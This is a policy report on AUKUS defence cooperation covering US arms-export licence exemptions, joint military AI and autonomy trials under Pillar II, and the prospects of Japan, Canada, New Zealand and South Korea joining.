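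Another company asked about an American firm hired by Australia's defence department to give advice based entirely on Australian information. The State Department replied that the firm still needs approval if the advice is classified and concerns excluded intelligence equipment, even if it uses no American hardware or technical data. It added that advice does not become classified merely because the adviser has read classified documents.

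Governments can also share technology through cooperative programmes that the three defence departments run under their own agreements. These programmes have separate legal authority, so the ITAR exemptions generally do not apply to them. If the algorithm belonged to such a programme, government laboratories could share it under the programme's terms.

### Canada's older exemption

Canada has its own exemption, Section 126.5, which rests on different legal authority. It is easier to qualify for because it has no authorised-user requirement, but it covers only unclassified items. Its list of exclusions, as published in the Federal Register in 2014, included everything on the international missile-control list, along with classified items and services.

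Neither the Section 126.7 exemption for Australia and Britain nor Canada's exemption is broader in every respect. Australian and British users can exchange many classified items that Canadians cannot. But companies complained that the draft Section 126.7 list of exclusions was in some ways stricter than Canada's, and the State Department removed the source code entry partly for this reason. For unclassified work, a Canadian firm may have less paperwork than an Australian one.

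In both rounds of comments, some commenters asked for Canada to join the newer arrangement. The State Department answered that Congress had authorised it only for Australia and Britain. Canada does share the fast-track deadlines for licences. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative think tank, wants the Australian and British exemption to serve as a model for tiered exemptions with more allies. Washington would also have to decide how much to exclude from those exemptions.

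### How much trade the exemption frees

The best available figures come from the State Department, which checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain. It found that about 18 per cent were for items that the excluded list would keep out of the exemption, and it processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days.

If 18 per cent is typical, the list affects a minority of trade. But the figure counts requests regardless of value or importance, so a routine spare part counts as much as a new sonar. It also omits projects that companies never proposed because they expected trouble. The department does not date the sample. If the requests were made after September 2024, most were for items the list did not exclude, and companies were applying for some other reason. Perhaps a partner had not enrolled, the contract was too large, or the company trusted a licence more than its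 own reading of the rules.

Nobody has published a count of transfers under the exemption. Users decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions and do not notify the department beforehand, though they must keep records. The number of authorised users shows interest, but some of the 700 may never have used the exemption. The average of 16.6 days covers only the time officials spent on an application. Companies may have to negotiate an agreement first, which can take far longer, as Saber Astronautics found.

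Critics argue that the excluded list removes much of the exemption's value because it covers what AUKUS was created to share. The rules do not name the commenters, one of whom estimated that transferring submarine manufacturing skills would take about 200 manufacturing licence agreements. Others objected to the exclusion of hypersonic weapons know-how, classified encryption and classified parts for the F-35 fighter's engine. Many asked the department to narrow or remove the entry on naval acoustics. Two commenters opposed the exemption outright because they feared it would lead to unsecured trade in munitions.

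The State Department gave legal reasons for some of the exclusions. The Arms Export Control Act requires many of the missile exclusions, and nuclear propulsion technology has to move under a separate defence agreement. For other entries, the department cited national security and said officials needed to review each export individually. It agreed that some manufacturing know-how was critical to AUKUS work on hypersonic weapons but kept it excluded after consulting the US Defense Department. It also argued that if it gave up control over sales to other countries, the law would require many more exclusions.

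The legal reasons are convincing, although critics say the missile entry goes further than the law requires. The security reasons are harder to assess because the department refused to publish its reasoning for individual entries. The acoustic exclusion is plausible, since an adversary could learn from a good detection algorithm what American sonar can hear and therefore how quiet its submarines need to be. That risk better justifies controlling the trained weights and the best recordings than requiring a licence to discuss unclassified methods. On AI, the critics are mostly right about underwater acoustics but less so about drones and other software, much of which the exemption now covers.

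### The 2026 review of the Munitions List

The Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to review the Munitions List periodically. According to PolicyRisk's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form*, a summary of federal notices, the State Department sought comments until 30 November 2026 on a broad review of the list and the related definitions and licence exemptions. The stated aim is to focus on the most sensitive items, remove others and add ways to export without a licence. In early December the consultation had only just closed, so companies still had to work with the existing exemption and excluded list.

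The State Department has also been changing the Munitions List piece by piece. Its August 2025 revision included a new licence exemption for some uncrewed underwater vehicles (State Department, 2025). In July 2026 it issued a rule removing some firearm silencers from the list (State Department, 2026), and in August it removed certain civil aircraft fitted with protective equipment.

Two unfinished changes matter more for AI. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, reported that the State Department planned to revise the definition of a defence service and add certain military and intelligence services to the Munitions List. This could change what advice an AI company may give an allied force without approval. The second change is temporary wording that keeps some intelligence analytics software under control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *temporary export control change for military electronics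 extended* explains that the department adopted it because it worried exporters would read a 2014 revision as freeing that software. In August 2026 the department extended the wording to 30 August 2028.

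## Joint AI development and trials under AUKUS Pillar II

Australia, Britain and the United States have been testing military AI together since 2023 under AUKUS Pillar II. They have exchanged algorithms, retrained them in flight and used them to analyse one another's sonar data. But they have published almost no performance figures, and it is hard to tell whether any of this AI is in regular service. None of the work they have described in public involves a frontier model.

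### From idea to fielded system

Pillar II began with cyber, AI and autonomy, quantum technologies, and undersea systems. In 2022 the partners added hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the last two as enabling workstreams that support the others. Working groups from the three countries manage the individual technologies. *AUKUS Pillar Two*, a mid-2023 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed another group for integrating AI because AI would affect most of the other technologies.

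Companies usually enter through innovation challenges, in which the three governments set a common theme and invite proposals. The first, on electronic warfare, opened in March 2024. Eleven months later, Australia awarded two winners contracts worth just over A$8 million in total, according to a June 2026 talk by David Nockels, who runs Pillar II for Australia (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*). The second, on communicating with and controlling undersea drones, opened in March 2025 and drew more than 275 submissions. Three Australian companies won contracts worth over A$6 million to demonstrate their products later in 2026.

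CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection* (August 2025) calls these sums modest and notes that each "joint" challenge consists of three national challenges run in parallel. A company that wins in Australia gets an Australian contract, but apparently still has to find its own buyers in the UK and the US.

Promising products then go into military exercises, where engineers can fix faults alongside the people using the equipment. After that, each country decides for itself whether to buy. Pillar II has no general procurement fund, although the partners have a US$252 million pool for hypersonic flight tests. Australia pays for its purchases through the Integrated Investment Program, the defence department's overall plan for buying equipment.

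Nockels says this is deliberate. In his view, innovation programmes often fail because they operate in isolation, whereas a project tied to the main equipment plan has funding and an owner who wants the result. Companies often ask him where the Pillar II contracts are, and he tells them few will be exclusively for Pillar II. But a joint project has to compete with other military priorities in three separate budgets, and if one country refuses to fund it, the partners can end up with different equipment again.

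### The April 2023 trial

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised the first AUKUS AI trial at Upavon, in Wiltshire, on 28 April 2023. Machines from the three countries worked as a swarm, coordinating their own movements, to detect and track military targets in real time. The vehicles in the trial included Blue Bear Ghost drones, Challenger 2 tanks and a hired Abbot self-propelled gun, according to C4ISRNET's *From drones to sonobuoys, AUKUS partners betting on AI* (2024).

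The US Defense Department's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* lists several firsts for the three countries, including retraining models during flight and exchanging models between countries. Recognition models often do badly on vehicles or terrain missing from their training data, and retraining in flight lets a drone swarm learn a new target without waiting for the next software release. Exchanging models lets one country's drones use models built by another's developers.

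The department did not publish how many targets the swarm found, how often it was wrong, or whether the retrained models did better than the originals. The trial is good evidence that the three countries' software could work together, but it provides very little information about how well that software would work in combat.

### Maritime Big Play and related exercises

Most of the later trials were part of Maritime Big Play, a multi-year series of naval experiments, or of larger exercises held around the same time. The results below come mainly from the Australian Department of Defence's public record of the trials.

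| Exercise | What the partners tried | What they published about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warrior, October 2024 | Operators in Australia controlled vehicles off the US coast, and operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, Australia | Control worked in both directions. No figures for delays or lost connections |
| Talisman Sabre, July 2025 | Operators in Australia controlled Excalibur, a large British undersea drone, in British waters | Control worked |
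| Talisman Sabre, July 2025 | AI on air, land and sea vehicles helped forces to detect, disrupt and delay a mock amphibious landing | Crews simulated the strikes. No comparison with the same defence without AI |
| Maritime Big Play, late 2025 | More than 200 people tested about 30 products off Australia's east coast | The number of products, but not how many worked |
| Army Warfighting Experiment, March 2026 | Forces on Salisbury Plain shared drone and sensor data through one command hub | Data moved in near real time. No accuracy figures |

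In the late 2025 exercise, Speartooth, an Australian undersea drone, served as a test bed for payloads from across the three countries. This tested more of what a joint force would need than controlling a drone from the other side of the world, which is mostly an achievement in communications.

The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) lists the partners' aims for the series in 2026 as a shared approach to control software, a common baseline for autonomous systems and a simulated environment for testing. These are basic requirements for a combined fleet. If the navies were still working towards them in February 2026, the earlier demonstrations probably relied on connections engineers had built specifically for those events.

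### Submarine hunting on the P-8A

The most convincing AI project so far helps aircraft find submarines. The aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that pick up underwater sound and transmit it to the crew, who may have a lot of it to sort through. All three countries fly the Boeing P-8 and use sonobuoys. In January 2024, C4ISRNET quoted US official Michael Horowitz as saying the partners were developing an algorithm that would let each country's P-8s use data from the others' buoys.

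The partners first ran the algorithms on an Australian P-8A during Talisman Sabre in July 2025, at least 18 months after work began. The licence exemption excludes most software of this kind, so the partners presumably shared it under a separate agreement between governments.

The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms allow forces to locate and identify submarines more quickly than human operators could alone, but it gives no times, detection rates or false-alarm rates. Speed by itself is a poor measure, since a fast program can still mistake many other objects for submarines. A proper test would have crews search for the same submarine with and without the algorithms. The partners may well have done this and, understandably, kept the results secret, but outsiders cannot tell how much the algorithms help.

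It is also uncertain how widely crews use the P-8 algorithm. The United States Studies Centre credited the partners with "fielding" such an algorithm in May 2025, two months before its first use on an Australian aircraft. American crews may have had it earlier. The Australian account mentions its use in an exercise but not on routine patrols.

### Why sharing is hard even among three allies

American officials mark a lot of electronic-warfare material NOFORN, meaning that no foreign national may see it. CSIS gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose electronic-warfare software needs regular reprogramming. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an American squadron does this for American F-35s, while a separate laboratory does it for Australian and British ones. In 2023, regulations made it extremely difficult for the two teams' engineers to work together. Unless the rules have eased since,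 a joint model for recognising radar signals would probably split into American and allied versions, with the allied one trained on less data.

Separate classified networks make it hard to share data even when everyone has permission to see it. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a common secure platform as the key missing piece of AUKUS and suggests linking the three countries' classified clouds so that the partners could share datasets and develop AI models together. The US Defense Department requested US$5 million for a cloud-based AUKUS AI Hub in May 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS status update*. The problem evidently remained two years later, when CSIS was still urging the partners to build a system for exchanging large amounts of classified data in real time. The Salisbury Plain experiment had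 a shared hub, but a permanent network for training models would have to meet much stricter security requirements.

Partners also need to label their data consistently. If one navy labels a recording "submarine" and another labels a similar one "possible diesel submarine, distant", a developer who combines the two collections has to decide whether the labels match, usually without having been present for the recordings. iTnews' *Defence making data prep moves under 'opaque' AUKUS pillar* reports that Australia's defence scientists sought a contract team to gather data from exercises and operations, identify gaps and create a taxonomy of labels. The scientists also wanted plans for collecting "ground truth", a record of what was actually there when a sensor picked something up.

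Britain and the United States have had similar difficulty connecting their defences against drones. In March 2026 they signed a declaration of intent to establish common data standards for these defences (Scher, 2026, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*). This is a practical step, but it covers only two of the three AUKUS countries and one type of equipment. Broader software standards will be harder to agree on because the American services do not agree among themselves. CSIS found that the US Air Force alone used many standards for connecting software from different suppliers, while the Army had its own and a civilian consortium was promoting another.

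Updates are a further problem because a new version of a model can fail at something the old version did well. Such failures are difficult to find by inspecting the model, so someone has to test each new version. If each AUKUS country insists on its own tests, one update needs three approvals, and a company that improves its model every month could spend much of its time waiting.

Retraining in flight makes this even harder, because the aircraft lands with a different model from the one officials approved before take-off. Officials would have to approve the retraining method instead, with limits on what the model may learn and a way to restore the earlier version. The test environment the Royal Navy describes could avoid some duplication if all three countries accepted its results, but they do not appear to have agreed to do so.

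Companies also have trouble getting their people and computer systems approved. In June 2026 Nockels named cybersecurity accreditation as one of the most pressing barriers, and said officials would look for practical changes that the three countries could start on by the end of the year. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald complained that British experts can lose their security clearance when they go to support an AUKUS partner, and cannot work usefully on their return until they regain it. The UK Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) includes the firm's evidence and asks the government to produce a plan within six months to let clearances continue or have the partners recognise each other's clearances.

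### The first signature project

The three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first signature project on 30 May 2026. It will supply payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles (undersea drones), with deliveries from 2027. A payload is whatever the vehicle carries to do its job, such as a sensor or a weapon. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists missions including protecting seabed infrastructure, surveillance, strikes, hunting submarines and clearing mines.

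According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each country will first develop its own payloads, focusing on a different type of effect, and make them fit the other countries' vehicles. The partners will then develop and produce payloads together. They also plan shared standards and common control systems.

The 2027 date looks achievable largely because the first phase requires little joint development. Nockels said Australia would use existing suppliers and concentrate on payloads it was already considering for its national programme, though the partners had not settled the final list in June. The payloads delivered in 2027 will therefore probably be national equipment adapted for three fleets. That would still be valuable, since a navy could buy an ally's sensor without redesigning its own vehicle. The fact sheet gives no date for the second phase.

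In September 2026, Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo, which the United States and Australia had developed together, at a range in Scotland, in a test that showed how the physical side might work. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) called it a historic live firing and the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, adds that the torpedo was inert and that the US Navy described the launch as a proof of concept. It was meant to prove the connection between weapon and vehicle. Neither account mentions AI choosing a target.

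The fact sheet does not mention AI either, although the vehicles will need some. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so a submerged drone must often navigate and interpret its sensors without help. The partners will also have to decide who receives the data it collects. Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea, not everyone will* argues that the advantage will go to whoever sets the standards, owns the networks and approves the users, because access rules determine who gets a live feed rather than a later briefing.

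### The UK–US partnership on AI and autonomy

On 22 September 2026 Britain announced the start of work on a separate AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. It brings together the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Prime Minister's Office says the two bodies will deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster and help Britain detect threats to its infrastructure, from sea lanes to airspace.

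The partnership is meant to build on AUKUS, but Australia is not part of it. Two countries can usually agree faster than three, and these two offices are closer to day-to-day AI work than a general technology working group. But they may settle on data formats or security rules that Australia then has to adopt or work around.

So far the partnership is mainly a statement of intent. The government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects when Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported on it the next day. Meanwhile, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a March 2026 directive told departments to prioritise British AI suppliers, and the government has a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit to reduce reliance on foreign providers for security-critical work. Britain can favour its own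 suppliers and still cooperate with the United States, for instance by contributing British-made applications to a joint system, but it has not explained how the partnership will choose between American and British products.

### The record after five years

In May 2025 the United States Studies Centre called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem". It argued that the partners had chosen a long list of technologies before deciding what they needed them for. Pillar II had no dedicated funding at any stage of development, and the governments took three years to decide that the money would come from existing programmes. Institutional ownership was also weak. Britain's defence ministry had replaced its entire Pillar II team, and the post of senior AUKUS adviser in the US Defense Department was vacant. Australia's submarine agency, by comparison, had more than 550 employees. The centre wanted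 a shared fund and no more than three leading projects.

Other critics focused on results. Ian Langford, quoted in Security & Defence PLUS's *AUKUS Pillar II is not delivering on its promise* (2025), said in August 2025 that Pillar II had produced "no demonstrator, no deployed prototype". This was too harsh, since the P-8A trial had taken place a month earlier. CSIS was more careful, acknowledging successful experiments but no new trilateral capability that would strengthen deterrence. Abraham Denmark, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, had welcomed the Upavon trial in 2023, when he was the US defence secretary's AUKUS adviser. In April 2026 the UK Defence Committee called progress inadequate and said Pillar II was "rapidly losing credibility".

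Nockels rejects the claim that Pillar II has delivered nothing and says much of the work is classified. His public list for the previous year includes the AI work, hypersonic flight tests and quantum-clock trials. He also reports nearly 2,500 notifications and more than A$460 million of licence-free exports from Australia to its partners. Those exports show that companies use the new trade rules, but they do not measure joint development.

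CSIS had become somewhat more positive by AUKUS's fifth anniversary in September 2026. Its *AUKUS five progress challenges and way forward* (2026) credits the partnership with meaningful progress. *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026) concludes that the partnership has built the scaffolding for deterrence and now has to prove that it can bear weight. Both judgements also cover the submarine programme, so they are weak evidence about Pillar II alone.

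In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros argues that successful experiments do not by themselves give the armed forces anything they can use. Barros would start with an operational problem that all three countries share, check whether existing equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could solve it, and experiment only on what remained. Barros would judge success by performance against agreed requirements and by the time between agreeing a need and first fielding a solution, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

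The AI record supports this argument. The P-8A project began with three forces that had the same aircraft and task, and it has gone further than the Upavon swarm, which looks more like a technology developed before anyone had identified a use for it. Barros proposes working through existing institutions, which fits Australia's funding method better than a new shared fund does. That method has an advantage, because a fund can pay for a prototype that no service has agreed to buy. But it works only if all three countries reserve money for the same need at about the same time, and the signature project will be the first serious test of whether they can.

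### How much of this involves frontier models

None of the publicly known AI work under AUKUS Pillar II involves frontier AI. The trials use narrow military algorithms that recognise targets, sort underwater sound or help vehicles operate. Classified projects could be different, but the governments have given no sign of it.

The model exchange at Upavon is a poor guide to sharing frontier AI. The three governments had arranged the development of those models and could agree among themselves to swap them. With a commercial frontier model, they would also need the developer's consent to move the weights or install a copy on an allied network.

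This is most likely to change in the UK–US partnership. Britain says it will use the latest AI from both sides of the Atlantic, which could include frontier models, but neither government has named a model or a supplier.

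## Bringing further countries into AUKUS Pillar II

Australia, Britain and the United States have considered four more countries for Pillar II: Japan, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. None has become a member. Only Japan is publicly known to have taken an active part, in a two-day test of underwater communications in July 2025.

### Who the partners have considered

In April 2024 the three governments said they were considering cooperation with Japan, citing its strengths and its close defence ties with each of them, Naval Technology reported. Their defence ministers also announced principles for bringing new partners into specific projects, according to Australian Defence Magazine (2025). The ministers said they would consider a country's technological innovation, financing, industrial strengths, ability to protect sensitive information and effect on peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific.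 They set no thresholds, so a government cannot tell from the list whether it qualifies. An inability to protect information is most likely to rule a country out, because a leak by one partner can harm all the others.

In September 2024 the three leaders named maritime autonomous systems, such as drone boats and undersea drones, as the first area for work with Japan. They also began consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea "to identify possibilities for collaboration", according to The Washington Times (2024). Those consultations have not led to any announced project.

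| Country | Public role in Pillar II by late 2026 | What helps its case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Observer, then an active participant in one trial | Fast-growing defence projects with Australia and the United States | Few security-cleared staff in industry, and its own arms-export rules |
| Canada | Consultations only | Five Eyes membership and an older ITAR exemption | Outside the Section 126.7 exemption |
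| New Zealand | Consultations only | Five Eyes membership | Political opposition at home |
| South Korea | Consultations only | A large arms industry | American control over resale, and strained relations with Washington |

Enlargement seems to have become a low priority since then. When Nockels listed a year of Pillar II achievements in June 2026, he mentioned Japan once, for the 2025 trial. British and Australian ministers reviewed Pillar II that month without naming a further partner, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026). Shephard's *Five years on* reported in October that the three governments had not yet said what would follow the first signature project. Countries hoping to join the next one therefore do not know what to prepare for.

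### Japan's part in the underwater trial

The trial took place at Jervis Bay, Australia, on 16 and 17 July 2025, during the Talisman Sabre exercise. It was the first Pillar II activity that Japan had joined as more than an observer, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense in *Japan's participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (2025). The four countries used sound to send instructions to an undersea drone and assessed how well their systems worked together. The Australian Department of Defence says the drone could receive a new task without surfacing. A drone that has to surface for orders loses time and may give away its position.

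The governments did not publish the range, the data rate or the number of failed messages, or say which equipment Japan supplied. The trial shows that Japan can work with the three members on a shared signal, which requires each country to reveal only the format of its messages. That makes it a sensible first project for a non-member, but the trial offers little guidance on how the four countries would share the software inside the drone.

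### Joining one project or the whole arrangement

A country that joins one project gets access only to the meetings, data and equipment needed for that project, on terms negotiated case by case, and the three members have offered nothing broader. A senior US official told DefenseScoop that Japan was joining a project and that three other countries were in talks, but expected the name AUKUS to stay.

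Joining the arrangement itself would mean taking part in the working groups, helping to decide which technologies come next, and having a say in common standards. Otherwise, Japan could end up building equipment to a standard that the three members had already settled. Its companies would also lack a direct voice in the AUKUS industry forum, where senior officials from the three countries meet their own trade associations.

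Joining Pillar II would not bring a country under the Section 126.7 exemption, which Congress authorised only for Australia and Britain. Even if the three governments admitted Japan to every working group, an American company would still need a licence to send controlled code there.

### A Japanese firm in a maritime autonomy project

Suppose a Japanese company makes an acoustic modem and software that turns the sounds the modem receives into instructions for an undersea drone. The AUKUS partners want to install them on an Australian drone that has American navigation software. They then want the companies to write a program together that lets the drone choose its route and report what it finds.

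The Japanese company's participation first requires export licences. The company cannot become an authorised user under the AUKUS licence exemption, and the exemption does not cover a transaction with even one unapproved participant. The American supplier therefore needs a technical assistance agreement that names the Japanese company. The Australian firm needs a permit to send its controlled technology to Japan, and the Japanese company needs its own government's approval to export its software. If the American and Australian firms already share code under the exemption, they must keep that code from the Japanese team or bring it under the new agreement.

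Once the project uses classified material, the governments also need an information-security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's secrets and not to pass them on without consent. Japan signed one with the United States in 2007, with Australia in 2012 and with Britain in 2013. These bilateral agreements are awkward for a shared program. If an Australian team built a mission file from American and British recordings, it would need consent from both governments before showing it to Japanese engineers. A four-way arrangement could give standing consent for certain kinds of data, although material marked NOFORN would remain off limits.

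The engineers also need security clearances. Japan's 2013 secrecy law covers defence secrets, but nearly everyone cleared under it has been a public official. A second law, in force since May 2025, extended clearances to sensitive information about economic security, such as weaknesses in infrastructure and supply chains, and was meant to cover many more company employees. With the employee's consent, officials check matters such as criminal record, finances, family and use of drugs or alcohol. The newer law should make clearances more familiar to Japanese companies, but the older one still applies to military secrets, so engineers cleared for a supply-chain project may need another check before they work on a drone.

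Foreign governments then have to accept those clearances, which is still a problem among the existing members. In February 2026, British and Australian ministers agreed to speed up work on clearances, staff mobility and cybersecurity standards between their two countries, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

Ownership of the parts each company brings is fairly easy to settle. The Japanese company can keep the modem code and the American company the navigation code. But if both companies retrain a model on Australian recordings, nobody can separate their contributions afterwards. The contract has to specify in advance who may copy the weights, retrain them and use them in other products. The Japanese company should at least insist on keeping a usable copy of the version it helped to train, or it could lose the benefit of its work when the project ends.

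Finally, the company may want to sell the joint program to the Philippines. It would need approval from Tokyo and, because the program contains American technical data, from the State Department. Australia and possibly Britain would also have a say over what they had contributed. Any of these governments could block the sale. The company could protect its existing business by keeping the original modem as a separate product and refusing American technical advice on it, but this would make the cooperation less useful.

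A determined Japanese company could probably supply the drone's modem, agree on message formats and join unclassified sea trials. It would most likely be unable to work on the software that interprets the sounds the drone picks up, because even Australian and British companies need a licence for software that recognises submarines. The company might well end up supplying the equipment that sends the drone's messages without ever seeing the software that selects what to report.

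### Obstacles in the candidate countries

Japan long limited its exports of finished arms to a few mostly non-combat uses, such as rescue, transport and minesweeping, but allowed more freedom for equipment developed jointly with other countries. In April 2026 it was reviewing its arms-transfer principles and the guidelines for applying them, and Australia welcomed the review, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense in *Joint Statement Australia-Japan Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2026). Looser rules would make Japan a more useful supplier, but the United States could still veto transfers of anything containing American technology.

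Japan also needs Pillar II less than it did in 2024, because it has found other ways to cooperate. By April 2026 Australia had signed contracts for its first three Japanese-designed frigates, and the two countries had agreed on a framework for joint work on the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an Australian drone that flies alongside crewed aircraft. In July they completed field trials of the Boobook laser, their first jointly developed defence technology, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense in *Ministerial statement on enhancing Australia-Japan defence cooperation* (2026). They plan to test autonomous systems on Australian ranges, which covers much of what Pillar II offered Japan. Neither ministerial statement mentions AUKUS.

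The United States has been making separate arrangements with Japan. Japan Today's *U.S. and Japan agree to establish missile-production facility* reported that the two countries had agreed to build air-to-air missiles together in Japan. Japan is also developing a fighter with Britain and Italy. A project between two governments needs fewer permissions than one among four, and a project is easier to explain to taxpayers when it produces a ship or a missile.

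In New Zealand the argument is more about foreign policy than technology. Opponents, including the former prime minister Helen Clark, fear that joining would tie the country to American strategy against China, its largest trading partner. They also object to association with a partnership on nuclear-powered submarines, which New Zealand has banned from its waters since 1987. Pillar II does not involve nuclear propulsion, so membership would not break the ban, but the political debate continues.

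New Zealand's coalition government had sought closer relations with the United States before the November 2026 election, according to Chatham House's *Will New Zealand’s election change its foreign policy?* (2026). Two days after the vote, Lowy Institute's *New Zealand’s foreign policy could change* (2026) described the result as too close to call and forecast weeks of uncertainty. The three AUKUS members would be unwise to design a project around New Zealand before its next government has stated a position.

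South Korea has a commercial reason to be cautious about joining Pillar II. Greenwalt (2025), in *Retooling U.S Arms Cooperation for a More Dangerous World*, told a US Senate committee that South Korea had increased its arms sales to Poland because it could deliver faster and attached fewer restrictions than the United States. If South Korean companies put American code from a Pillar II project into their products, they would lose part of that advantage. In 2015 Washington reportedly blocked a sale of South Korean T-50 jets to Uzbekistan because the aircraft contained American technology.

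Relations between South Korea and the United States have also become strained. By August 2026 President Trump had scaled down military drills with South Korea and criticised it for not helping the United States fight Iran, according to CNA's *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security* (2026). South Korea could still gain from a project to develop something it did not intend to export, such as software for its own patrol aircraft.

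Canada looks like the easiest of the four to include. It already has intelligence ties and its own ITAR exemption, and mainly lacks a project to join.

### Looser groups

The AI Partnership for Defense requires much less of its members. The US Defense Department started it in 2020 as a forum where officials from 13 countries could discuss data, AI policy and responsible use. Canada, Japan and South Korea were among the founders, and Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined by 2021. Officials can usually compare general policies or testing methods without an export licence, and they don't have to wait for a joint weapons programme. The forum would be a good place to agree on how to label sensor data or report a model's error rate, both of which still need work under Pillar II. But members do not receive models or code through it, so it cannot replace a development project.

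The Partnership for Indo-Pacific Industrial Resilience, which the United States launched in 2024, deals with producing and repairing military equipment. All four candidates take part. In 2025 the US Defense Department announced a project to repair the radars of P-8 patrol aircraft in Australia and another to develop common standards for small drones. The drone project is more relevant to AI, because a developer could fit the same autonomy software to several countries' drones if their parts and connections were compatible. The software would still need an export licence. Japan or South Korea could therefore use the partnership to prepare equipment for later cooperation on AI without having to make a decision about AUKUS.

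### Extending the licence exemption

*Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* (Embree and Fein, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, proposes a "TRUST bubble" (Trusted Regulatory and Unified Security Transfer) to remove the licensing problem for more allies. The bubble would have three tiers, similar to levels of security clearance. Australia and Britain would be in the top tier, and countries in the lower tiers would receive narrower exemptions.

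The United States would place each country according to six criteria:

- export controls comparable to American ones
- a well-run system of security clearances
- a positive effect on the American defence industry
- the strength of the alliance
- cyber defences
- seriousness about defence spending, including clear progress towards 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035

Some conduct would disqualify a country, such as defence trade with China, Russia or Iran, a history of industrial espionage, or reliance on Huawei telecommunications networks. So would trade that gives China serious leverage, unless the country was working to reduce it. Washington would review members regularly and could revoke their privileges.

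This is more precise than the AUKUS principles, but applying it would be contentious. Japan would do well on alliance and industry but less well on clearances. New Zealand's 2025 defence plan aimed for spending of just over 2 per cent of GDP within eight years, far from the target. One of South Korea's main mobile operators has used Huawei equipment. British operators have used it too, and have until the end of 2027 to remove it from their 5G networks. A strict reading could therefore disqualify Britain, which Embree and Fein put in the top tier. American officials would have to use a lot of discretion, and allies could not be sure how they would use it.

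The power to revoke is reasonable from Washington's point of view, since a partner's security can deteriorate, but companies have to weigh that risk when deciding whether to build a product around American code. A notice period and a promise to keep supporting equipment already in service would reduce the risk without giving allies a veto.

Greenwalt would sort allies partly by the agreements they already have. The US Defense Department has reciprocal procurement agreements with 28 countries, and it could group those countries further by their intelligence-sharing or security-of-supply agreements. Greenwalt would begin with a much broader exemption for Australia and Britain. Other countries could receive similar exemptions or broad licences that cover a whole programme.

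A programme licence is probably the best option for the Japanese modem company. It could name all the participants and allow new versions of the software without a new application, and Washington would not have to open the rest of its defence trade to Japan. Even a general exemption would not remove every restriction. Greenwalt notes that weapons bought through the US government's Foreign Military Sales programme carry their own restrictions, and that Australia and Britain found the AUKUS exemption did not remove them.

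The existing exemption is also incomplete. Australia is lobbying Congress to use the 2027 defence authorisation act to extend it to more of the missile-related technology on the Excluded Technology List. Embree and Fein support much the same change. An ally that joined before Congress acted would take on new compliance work for an exemption that still excluded many of the items it wanted.

### Whether expansion is premature

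The United States Studies Centre argued in 2025 that the invitations to the four countries were premature. It said the three members were struggling with joint innovation and classification among themselves, and that the expansion looked more like an attempt to secure President Biden's legacy than a sign of success. The centre suggested jointly funded basic research as a way to involve the new countries, provided officials did not classify the work too early. ASPI has since warned that public support for AUKUS will be harder to sustain if Pillar II does not deliver.

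The signature project, on undersea drone payloads, supports the case made by critics of expansion. The members already have to make each payload fit three fleets on a tight schedule. Adding a Japanese or South Korean vehicle now would require them to design and test another set of connections with no extra time. It would be better to invite either country in the later phase, when the members will develop payloads together.

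Pacific Forum (2025), by contrast, argues that Japan has both the advanced technology and the reliable record of protecting it that Pillar II needs in a partner. Its evidence includes ASPI's technology tracker, which ranks Japan among the top five countries in eight of 64 fields. Tom Corben of the United States Studies Centre similarly credits Japan with advantages in niches such as quantum technology, uncrewed systems, cybersecurity and AI. However, the tracker mostly measures influential research papers, and strong research does not guarantee that a company has a product ready for use at sea.

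Underwater communications is a weak example for supporters of expansion. Many companies in the three member countries responded to the AUKUS innovation challenge on this subject, so the members have plenty of potential suppliers, though they may still need help. Japan took part in the Jervis Bay trial of underwater communications, but nothing published about the trial identifies a Japanese technology that the other participants lacked.

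Lithium-ion batteries for submarines are a better example. Japan put the first submarine with such batteries into service in 2020, and South Korea has developed its own. Experience of operating them safely in a sealed hull would help anyone designing large undersea drones. Even so, the AUKUS members could buy batteries or fund a joint project without admitting either country to Pillar II.

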